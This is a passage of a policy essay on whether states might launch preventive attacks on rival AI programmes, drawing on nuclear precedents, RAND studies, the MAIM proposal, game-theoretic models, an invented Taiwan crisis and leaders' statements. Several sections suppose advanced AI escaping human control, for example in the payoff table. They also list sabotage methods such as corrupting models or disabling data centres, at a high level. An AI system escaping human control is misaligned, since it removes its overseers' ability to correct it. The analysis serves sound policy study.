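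Iran was a harder target, with several large sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said the danger was immediate and began bombing on 13 June. American aircraft joined on 22 June, hitting the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

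Within a year of the raids, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and Israeli forces had killed Iran's supreme leader. In these cases, a single strike delayed the nuclear programme, and the attacker then had less information when deciding whether to strike again.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including attacks that governments only considered improves on Allison's method, because it lets Fuhrmann and Kreps compare states that worried about a programme with states that did not.

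Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the rival was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held governments back. They conclude that states accept serious consequences if they think a particular rival's bomb would threaten them badly enough.

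This supports the idea that beliefs about a rival's intentions matter a great deal, but the study measures those beliefs only indirectly, because researchers can look up past wars and types of government but usually not what a cabinet feared. All three conditions hold between the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea. They also held in 1964, when the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme. Because the study combines attacks that happened with attacks that governments only discussed, it is useful for explaining when governments become alarmed but less useful for predicting when they will attack.

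In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that strikes had delayed some nuclear programmes but worked badly when the attacker knew little about the programme or when the target had hidden its facilities or spread them across many sites. They applied both studies to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* in January 2012, when Israel and the United States were already threatening to attack.

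Other gaps in the record bias it in opposite directions. Historians know about Kennedy's interest in attacking China because American archives are fairly open. Chinese, Soviet and Israeli leaders probably discussed attacks that no researcher has found, so the list of cases is too short and too American. It also ends in 2000, before the strikes on Syria and Iran. No state has bombed a great power's nuclear programme in peacetime. Every peacetime target was much weaker than its attacker or the attacker's main ally, or had no way to stop the aircraft. In 2006 two former American defence officials urged Bush to destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad, an episode that *Military Strategy Magazine* treats as the latest example of an old argument for preventive war. Bush did not order the strike, and North Korea tested a nuclear device that October.

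The hardest cases to count are the programmes that never started because a government expected an attack, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. A threat that worked this way would leave no strike for Fuhrmann and Kreps to record, and often no document explaining why the government held back. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, hope for the same restraint.

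## Analyses of attacks on AI programmes

Researchers know of no case in which a state attacked a rival to keep it from AGI, so they cannot test from experience whether the threat of sabotage would restrain an AI programme. They have instead applied the theory of preventive war to AI, asking what an attacker would gain and risk, and what its leaders would have to believe to think the gain worth the risk.

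### What an attacker would weigh

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper from 2025, asked whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes:

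- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

"Conflict" here includes both war and excessive demands by a rival that has become stronger. A government could therefore attack because it fears the concessions it would otherwise have to make in peacetime, which is the motive Fearon stressed.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of the RAND study, shows how the four variables work together. Let L be the loss a government expects if its rival gets AGI first and uses it against that government, on a scale where 1 is everything in dispute. Let m be the chance that this happens, e the chance that an attack prevents it, and k the expected cost of attacking. An attack pays when

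e × m × L > k

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10. A covert cyberattack with a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war then has an expected loss of 0.1, and a missile strike with a 5 per cent chance has an expected loss of 0.5.

| Case | L | m | e | Expected gain | Cost (k) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, decisive AI expected | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.1 | Yes |
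| Cyberattack, useful AI expected | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.1 | No |
| Cyberattack, conflict thought unlikely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.1 | No |
| Cyberattack, rival has good backups | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| Missile strike, decisive AI expected | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.5 | No |
| Missile strike, total and certain defeat expected | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |

Because the terms are multiplied, a low value for any one of them can prevent an attack. A government that expects its rival's AI to be decisive will still not attack if it thinks the two countries can get along, or if it thinks the rival's AI programme would recover within a week. In this example, only leaders who expect total defeat and see no other way to avoid it would fire missiles.

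Burdette and Demelash applied their framework to three scenarios for preventive military action. According to the abstract of a second version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop and adopt AGI. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind may believe it has time to catch up.

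They also found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The usual preventive attacker is a state that is falling behind, but a state with a monopoly also has something to lose, and it has several advantages as an attacker. It has seen what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. Its target is also weaker, and it might hope that its own AI would limit any retaliation. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly.

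Clark concludes from the study that if leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are more likely to attack, informing them could make war more likely. But he does not recommend keeping them uninformed, and ignorance would carry other risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction are also likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Such leaders might also change their minds suddenly during a crisis, with no time to check their advisers' claims.

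### Why beliefs matter more than the pace of AI

Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought large economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Many AI researchers expect it sooner. Mueller argues that the real timetable matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. A president who wrongly thinks a rival is six months from AGI faces the same temptation to attack as one who is right.

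Mueller argues that war over AI requires two conditions. AI has to give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity or a belief that they are invincible, and deterrence has to fail, so that they decide force is a good idea despite the risks. Most writing on AI and war is about the motive. Mueller stresses that many governments hate or fear each other without fighting, and he sees no reason why deterrence should work less well over AI unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

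Mueller thinks that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the harm to both sides is so clear. He worries more about attacks that look cheap, safe or easy to deny. An attacker could bomb a data centre, cut its power supply, corrupt a model, threaten investors or assassinate researchers. Russia, Ukraine and Israel have used many of these methods against their enemies' weapons programmes. A small attack could start a small war, which could then grow.

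### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the options for discouraging an attack into three approaches. One, which he calls "protect and preempt", is to make an attack unlikely to work. A government can shoot down incoming missiles, hide its laboratories, harden its buildings and software, and spread its computers over many sites so that losing one would not end the programme. These measures do not require the attacker to believe a threat. But the government has to pay for them in advance, and they can slow the AI work they protect. An attacker can also look for whatever is still exposed, and if it has little to lose by trying, poor odds may not deter it.

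"Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would help it. The United States and China already have large armed forces and nuclear weapons, so this may be cheaper than guarding every power line. Threatening to do the same damage in return is unlikely to be enough, because a state far behind in the race would lose little if both sides' data centres were destroyed. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player glad to give up a rook for the opponent's queen.

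The defender therefore has to threaten something worse, and the rival may not believe the threat. A nuclear threat is credible against a missile barrage but not against a computer virus that delays a training run by three weeks. If a government announces exactly which acts it will punish, its rival can safely do anything just short of them. And a government cannot retaliate for sabotage if it does not know who was responsible.

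"Reassure and reward" means making peace look better to the rival than attacking. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the future they faced under peace was intolerable, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same. Possible reassurances include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, openness about AI development, and even deliberately leaving American data centres exposed. But a suspicious rival will always find some action that seems to confirm its suspicions, and a change of government can undo any promise.

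Parts of these approaches work against each other. A country cannot protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure rivals. Sharing technology may ease a rival's fears but also improve its ability to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without undermining the others, such as spare capacity and better tools for tracing cyberattacks.

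He also advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military power of AGI if its rival is nervous. Washington could follow this advice only in part, because AI companies have more influence than the government over what people believe about AGI, and they have strong reasons to talk it up to investors.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if every government expects rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none should attempt one. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They also argue that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the current situation.

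"Superintelligence Strategy" modelled Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack with nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and if the threat succeeds, it never has to act. Under MAIM, however, a state has to strike before its rival finishes building something, relying on intelligence about a project that may be months from completion. A bid for superintelligence is also harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, because it may look much like the training of an ordinary commercial model.

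Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded for RAND within weeks. One of the three restates the objections in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

- The threat is not credible, because attacking a nuclear power's industry could start a far worse war than the one it was meant to prevent.
- Governments would have poor intelligence about how close a rival was.
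- There is no clear threshold at which an AI project becomes a reason to attack.
- Threatening preventive war would make the rivalry less stable.

The essay recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Other critics doubt that sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", in doubting that nuclear powers would go to war over AI research. They consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could effectively sabotage AI programmes, and note that experts disagree. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests changes that MAIM would need to deter anyone.

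Whether a rival would notice in time depends on how quickly AI improves. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives arguments on both sides. If AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch China off guard, but that would be surprising, since progress has been fairly steady. IAPS also thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons, partly because countries can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks. Leaders who trusted those systems would have less to fear from an American lead and less reason to carry out the MAIM threat.

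This is a problem for MAIM, because a threat of sabotage is credible only if the government making it plainly believes that losing the race would be a disaster. Leaders would therefore have to convince each other that they held the belief Burdette and Demelash found most likely to lead to an attack. If sabotage then failed, or someone mistook a commercial project for a bid for dominance, that belief would still give leaders a reason to try again with more force. Similarly, Iraq responded to Israel's bombing of Osirak with a larger and better-hidden programme.

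Supporters of MAIM can reply that governments may come to hold this belief anyway, and that clear warnings would then be safer than surprise. They could also argue that a state expecting sabotage will be more cautious. Debs and Monteiro's model, in which states do not start programmes they know will provoke an attack, gives them some support. But that result depends on the programme being visible and the attack being certain, and MAIM's critics doubt both.

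### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose an AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its own AI industry better able to survive an attack and build defences against any military use a rival found for AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country that expects to survive losing the lead has less reason to attack in order to keep it.

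In the formula, Rideout would lower L for the United States, because a rival's AGI would do the country less harm. It would also lower e for China, because an attack on American data centres would achieve less. Neither effect requires Chinese co-operation. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend dispersed, hardened sites with spare capacity if AGI depends on enormous data centres.

The strategy does much less to reassure Beijing. Protecting American data centres would not make an American lead less frightening to Chinese leaders, who might see the new defences as a sign that Washington was preparing to use its lead. They might also attack before the work was finished, since improving defences also give a rival a reason to act early. Companies would have to accept higher costs and slower work, and Mueller warns in his chapter that they may refuse.

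### When the reasons for racing are reasons for war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous. They examine the proposal, supported by some Americans, for a government project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. They note that this proposal makes sense only if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and governments are rational and well informed enough to foresee this. They do not say whether these assumptions are true.

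China would foresee the same advantage, so it would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival and to attack before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", although by the standard definitions it would be preventive. They think a rival might gamble on a limited strike, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons, hoping the United States would not risk its cities by escalating. An attack might be more tempting if it seemed unlikely to bring nuclear retaliation.

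They allow three exceptions. A country could race without a serious risk of war if its rivals did not realise how important superintelligence was, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. It could race in secret, though the project would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals could believe they might win the race, but then the race is close and the country could lose.

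To be decisive, the advantage must also arrive suddenly, because if AI improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere in time. But the faster AI improves, the harder it may be for its builders to control. If they lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would threaten the survival of their own country. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system would have extraordinary power at home, which could end democracy in the country that won.

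The argument is strong against people who want to race and also expect peace. It is weaker as a prediction of war, because its two assumptions are mostly about L and m. They don't establish whether an attack would work or how much the attacker would lose. Chinese leaders could agree that American superintelligence would be a catastrophe, conclude that they had no means of stopping it, and spy or negotiate instead.

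*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also holds that belief in a decisive strategic advantage gives states a reason for preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the common reply that the danger exists anyway because China is already racing. They argue that a country's decision to race or hold back affects how likely its rival is to race, so Washington cannot treat Chinese behaviour as fixed.

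### Games about the race

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Others model it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Which model fits depends on whether a country would gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint.

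| Belief | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead, no shared danger | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Always race |
| Modest lead, no shared danger | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if r is below 50% |
| Decisive lead, one chance in ten of losing control | 3 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −1 | Hold back if r is below 31% |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the others are trust dilemmas. In the bottom row, if either country races, there is a 10 per cent chance that AI escapes human control, giving both countries a payoff of −10 whichever of them built it. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint.

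RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, examines the choice between racing and slowing down. According to RAND's newsletter summary, each country may race because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. If both decide that the dangers of speed outweigh the benefits of being first, they could manage those dangers together.

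Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game where each can sabotage the other. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Co-operation would give the highest economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since players who expect to meet again can often sustain co-operation by threatening to punish cheating. Co-operation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

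These models represent each country as a single player and leave out other states, such as Taiwan, as well as the companies that build most AI. Their results also depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Root's players end up sabotaging each other because of the values he assigned to winning and losing, and a government with different values might act differently. The models are useful for showing that the belief that a lead would be decisive pushes countries towards racing and sabotage, while belief in a shared danger pushes them away from both.

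A trust dilemma also calls for a different remedy, because two countries that each prefer restraint only need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are possible because a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection that includes Mueller's chapter, think civilian and military AI are too entangled for inspectors to tell apart. The two pairs disagree partly because they have different inspection targets in mind. One enormous training project is easier to find than thousands of military uses of AI, as long as superintelligence does require an enormous project.

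### Why leaders might not act

The beliefs in these models may be rarer than they imply. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI, partly because superintelligence is still theoretical and leaders have no experience of it. Moltke could count Russian divisions and railway lines, but a minister warned about superintelligence in 2026 has mostly forecasts to rely on. A government might also doubt that it could destroy a rival's programme.

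They are less reassuring about a crisis that has already begun. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Secret cyberattacks are another danger. If one country had used them to disable part of the other's defences, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win, because only the attacker would know about the damage.

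They also criticise the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to race ahead and then negotiate from strength. In their reading, his plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. It then requires China either to accept an American safety regime or to have its government fall with losses Americans would tolerate.

### The missing cases

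No such attack is on record, so none of this work can establish how likely one is. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low, but they have no count of past cases to support that judgement, unlike Fuhrmann and Kreps, whose data support their findings on nuclear programmes. An analyst who chose other scenarios could reasonably reach a higher or lower estimate.

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, but AI programmes differ in what an attacker can destroy. Israel destroyed a reactor that had taken Iraq years to acquire. The core of a trained AI model is a very large file, which its owner can copy to another site in hours, so bombing the building might destroy only the computers. Nobody knows whether a successful attack on a leading AI company would delay it by a week or two years, or whether its rivals would catch up before it recovered.

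Analysts also know little about how Chinese leaders see the problem. Most of these studies come from American or European researchers who infer Chinese fears from what they would fear in China's position. Secrecy also makes it hard to be sure that no attack has happened. If a state had secretly damaged a rival's training run, the rival might have blamed faulty equipment, or noticed and kept silent.

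### A Taiwan crisis with and without the belief

The following crisis is invented for illustration. An American AI company is a few months ahead of its Chinese competitors. Chinese coast guard ships begin stopping vessels bound for Taiwan after a quarrel over the island's government. Insurers stop covering the route, and advanced chips stop leaving the island. Washington sends warships and bans all sales of AI chips to China. In the third week, Chinese intelligence, relying partly on guesswork, reports that the American company's newest system does most of its own research and may produce a far stronger successor within three months.

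Suppose first that both governments expect a decisive AI lead. Chinese leaders set L at 0.8 in the formula above. Their cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of working and an expected cost of 0.1, so it is worth launching if they think the chance of the United States gaining a decisive lead first and using it against them is above 25 per cent. Before the crisis they put that chance at 20 per cent and waited. The chip ban and the warships look like the start of what they feared, so they raise their estimate to 40 per cent.

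1. They order a covert attack on the power and cooling systems of several American data centres. Some officials object that the intelligence is weak, but others answer that in three months it will be too late to act.
2. American engineers find the intrusion after two sites fail. They cannot tell whether the same hackers have reached military networks, and the president's advisers assume that they have.
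3. The president also believes that the lead is decisive, so he refuses to pause the company's work or share its results, which might have calmed Beijing. He considers disabling Chinese data centres to protect the lead.
4. American bombers disperse and submarines leave port. The president means this as a precaution, but Chinese commanders fear that American AI can already find their mobile missiles, and they move the missiles out of their bases.
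5. Each government now has evidence that the other is preparing to strike. If both think that firing first has an advantage of 0.6 in Schelling's model, either will attack once it is more than 40 per cent sure that the other is about to.

Suppose instead that neither government expects a decisive lead, while the ships, the chip ban and the intelligence report stay the same. Chinese leaders expect the new American system to be useful, but they also expect to build or steal something similar within a year. They set L at 0.2, so attacking would do them more harm than good even if they were certain the Americans would use their lead against them.

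1. They read the intelligence report as one more sign that China needs chips, which makes them want the ban lifted.
2. American engineers find Chinese hackers in a company's network, and officials treat it as ordinary espionage. They expel some diplomats.
3. The president has no reason to protect a lead of a few months at the risk of war, so he can offer to relax the chip ban if the ship inspections stop.
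4. Both armed forces go on alert, because a war over Taiwan is still possible. But neither side thinks that AI has exposed its missiles. If they put the advantage of firing first at 0.1, either would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking.

The second crisis could still end in war. China claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller notes that in a war over the island either country might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it. But data centres would then be among many targets, and a three-month deadline in an intelligence report would not have caused the war.

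The two governments might also hold different beliefs. If only Chinese leaders expect a decisive lead, Washington may not understand why a routine product launch alarms them, and may announce one during the crisis. If only American leaders expect such a lead, they may think their position will improve with time and refuse a compromise over Taiwan that they would otherwise have accepted, and China would not know why.

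## What leaders and advisers say they believe

The outcome of the invented Taiwan crisis depended largely on what each government thought a lead in AI was worth. Real leaders and their advisers have discussed this in plans, speeches and essays. American leaders often insist that their country must win in AI, but they mean different things by winning. They predict war far less often, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, has repeatedly denied that war is inevitable.

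### American calls to win the race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, has made the most direct official case for a race. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leading AI and data centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and the project would get national priority for supplies. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

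The commissioners defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition combines AGI with superintelligence, so it is hard to tell whether they expected a very useful technology or a decisive one. In their introduction, they mention AI only as one of several industries that China subsidises, along with batteries and robotics.

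One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, explained the urgency to Reuters by saying that China was racing towards AGI and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Martina and Tong 2024). Katzke and Futerman think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would need to offer a decisive strategic advantage to be justified, which is a much larger gain than a shift in the balance of power.

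The commissioners also worried about war, writing that Xi had gathered so much personal power that probably nobody could dissuade him from a step that risked a catastrophic conflict. This fear about one man's judgement does not imply that war is coming, but a president who accepted it would raise his estimate of q, the chance of a later war in the preventive model.

Eight months later the Trump administration published its own aims in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump wrote at the front of the plan that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On the plan's official website, the administration explains the aim in more commercial terms, saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem (the chips, models and software that other people build on) will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This kind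 of dominance is more like Microsoft's position in office software than a military victory.

The military measures in *America's AI Action Plan* are mostly about using AI that already exists or soon will. They include faster adoption of AI by the Department of Defense and secure data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Democrats have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

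Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that in September 2026 Trump told journalists in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He was answering a question about slowing AI development. The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him.

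Trump repeated the slogan in capitals on Truth Social and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Innocent's *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026) reports that he said the winner would gain a decisive global advantage. At the White House on 29 September he said there would be no second place, according to *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

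In these remarks, Trump expresses a belief in a first-mover advantage and in a race that cannot be stopped, since he assumes that China would carry on if America slowed down. He does not predict war. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests that the same outlook made him unwilling to co-operate even on shared dangers.

Trump also made his own words harder to interpret. On the day of his "no second place" remark, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An American official who now speaks of winning in super intelligence may mean building AI that far surpasses humans or selling more AI products such as chatbots. A foreign analyst who knows only the older meaning could mistake a speech about trade for a bid for world domination.

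### Two ideas of victory

Officials and advisers around Trump have disagreed about what winning the AI race requires. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026), by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, describes the split. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that the world ran on American rather than Chinese technology.

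Policy on chips shows which of these ideas officials act on. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage should want to keep advanced chips out of China, even if American companies lose sales, while someone who wants American technology to spread should be more willing to sell China the chips. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Sacks argued that it would be better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also called the controls misguided. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were still advising Trump in September 2026, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026).

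The strongest claims about AI dominance have come from current and former AI industry workers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. He expected rivals to understand this. One reason he gave for offering China a deal was to avoid preventive attacks, in the form of "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI projects.

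In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a less violent version, in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either liberalise in exchange for AI's economic benefits or face a superior army. He hoped the democracies could make their lead last, which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. For Chinese Communist Party officials, this would mean the end of their government.

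| Who | What the winner would gain | What a loser would face |
|---|---|---|
| Helberg | A shift in the balance of power | A weaker position, of unstated size |
| *AI Action Plan* | Control of global standards, with economic and security benefits | Lost markets and influence |
| Trump | "Wins" | Unstated |
| Amodei | A durable lead for democracies | Pressure to change its system of government |
| Aschenbrenner | Military superiority, even over nuclear powers | Defeat, or a deal on the winner's terms |

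Under the formula for attacks on AI programmes, a cyberattack with a 50 per cent chance of working and an expected harm to the attacker of 0.1 is worthwhile only if L, the loss from a rival getting AGI first, is more than about a third of everything in dispute. This assumes a 60 per cent chance that the rival gets there first and uses its lead. The Action Plan's idea of victory probably implies a loss below that threshold, Aschenbrenner's implies one far above it, and Trump's slogan could mean either.

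Amodei may still have held his earlier view when he called for a slowdown in 2026, since a person can believe that a Chinese lead would be a disaster and that losing control of AI would be worse. Two rival countries that each fear the other's lead, but fear losing control of AI more, may have reason to hold back together, as in the trust dilemma. Each needs to know, however, that the other also fears losing control more.

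### What Chinese plans and leaders say

American worries that China is racing to develop AI go back to 2017, when China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that AI was a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

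Later Chinese plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. According to Liu's article in Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry but did not give one country lasting control over the others.

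Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI". A Chinese official who uses it may have in mind a system with many industrial uses, while an American reader may picture a machine that outperforms every scientist.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Those who think China is racing can point to the ambitions of Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies now aiming for superintelligence. Chinese advances also alarm US officials. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive.

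Those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI point to funding and computing power. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has also not centralized control of the country's computing power, which a state project to reach AGI by scaling up models would probably require. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body to interact with the physical world, so they see less reason to rely entirely on larger language models.

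Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, says that the United States is running a sprint and China a marathon, but he does not think this makes Beijing willing to slow down. He says that because Chinese models are behind American ones, Chinese officials regard runaway AI as an American problem that Washington can solve by slowing down on its own. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that no AGI race was under way in 2025, although some people in government and industry already believed one was.

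The evidence on spending and computers is stronger than published plans, because a government would leave a secret programme out of its plans but would find a very large computing project hard to hide. However, this evidence shows what China is doing now rather than what it wants. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so focusing on practical uses suits them whether or not their leaders would prefer to race. If they obtained enough chips, or if an American company made a sudden breakthrough, Beijing's priorities might change. Aschenbrenner himself placed the Chinese government's mobilisation for AGI in the future.

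The dispute over whether China is racing matters for war as well as commerce. An American president who wrongly believes that China is racing may refuse a pause that would have been safe. Chinese leaders who are not racing might wrongly conclude from American talk of dominance that they must start. But China could want AI mainly for factories and hospitals and still consider sabotage if its leaders came to think that an American company was about to build superintelligence.

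### Xi and the Thucydides Trap

Xi has used Allison's phrase in many meetings with Americans. The Free Press, an American online publication, dates his use of it to at least 2014. *Thucydides Returns*, in the newsletter globalrealist, gives several later examples.

| Date | Occasion | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Xi meets American senators in China | The trap is not inevitable |
| April 2024 | Ambassador Xie Feng speaks with Allison at Harvard | "Why should we still jump headlong into it?" |
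| November 2024 | Xi meets Biden in Lima | The trap is not a historical inevitability |
| May 2026 | Xi meets Trump in Beijing | The world is watching whether the two countries can "transcend" it |
| September 2026 | Xi speaks at the White House | "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome" |

In his White House speech, Xi responded to the American idea of a race with one winner (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026, in English). He accepted that the two countries compete, but said the competition should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not a wrestling match that one side wins and the other loses. He also asked for regular talks between the two militaries and better ways to communicate in a crisis. In the Chinese text (Xinhua, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）*, 2026), he said that the trap can be crossed, using the verb *kuayue*, which suggests an obstacle that is still there.

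Commentators have drawn different conclusions from these remarks. Wang (2026), in the Asia Times article *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, reads the September line as a constructive offer in which each country can pursue its ambitions without seeing the other's success as an existential threat.

Others heard Xi's remark in May as a warning. TIME, in *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'* (de Guzman, 2026), and The Free Press both used that word. Xi asked whether the two countries could avoid the trap, which raises the possibility that they might not.

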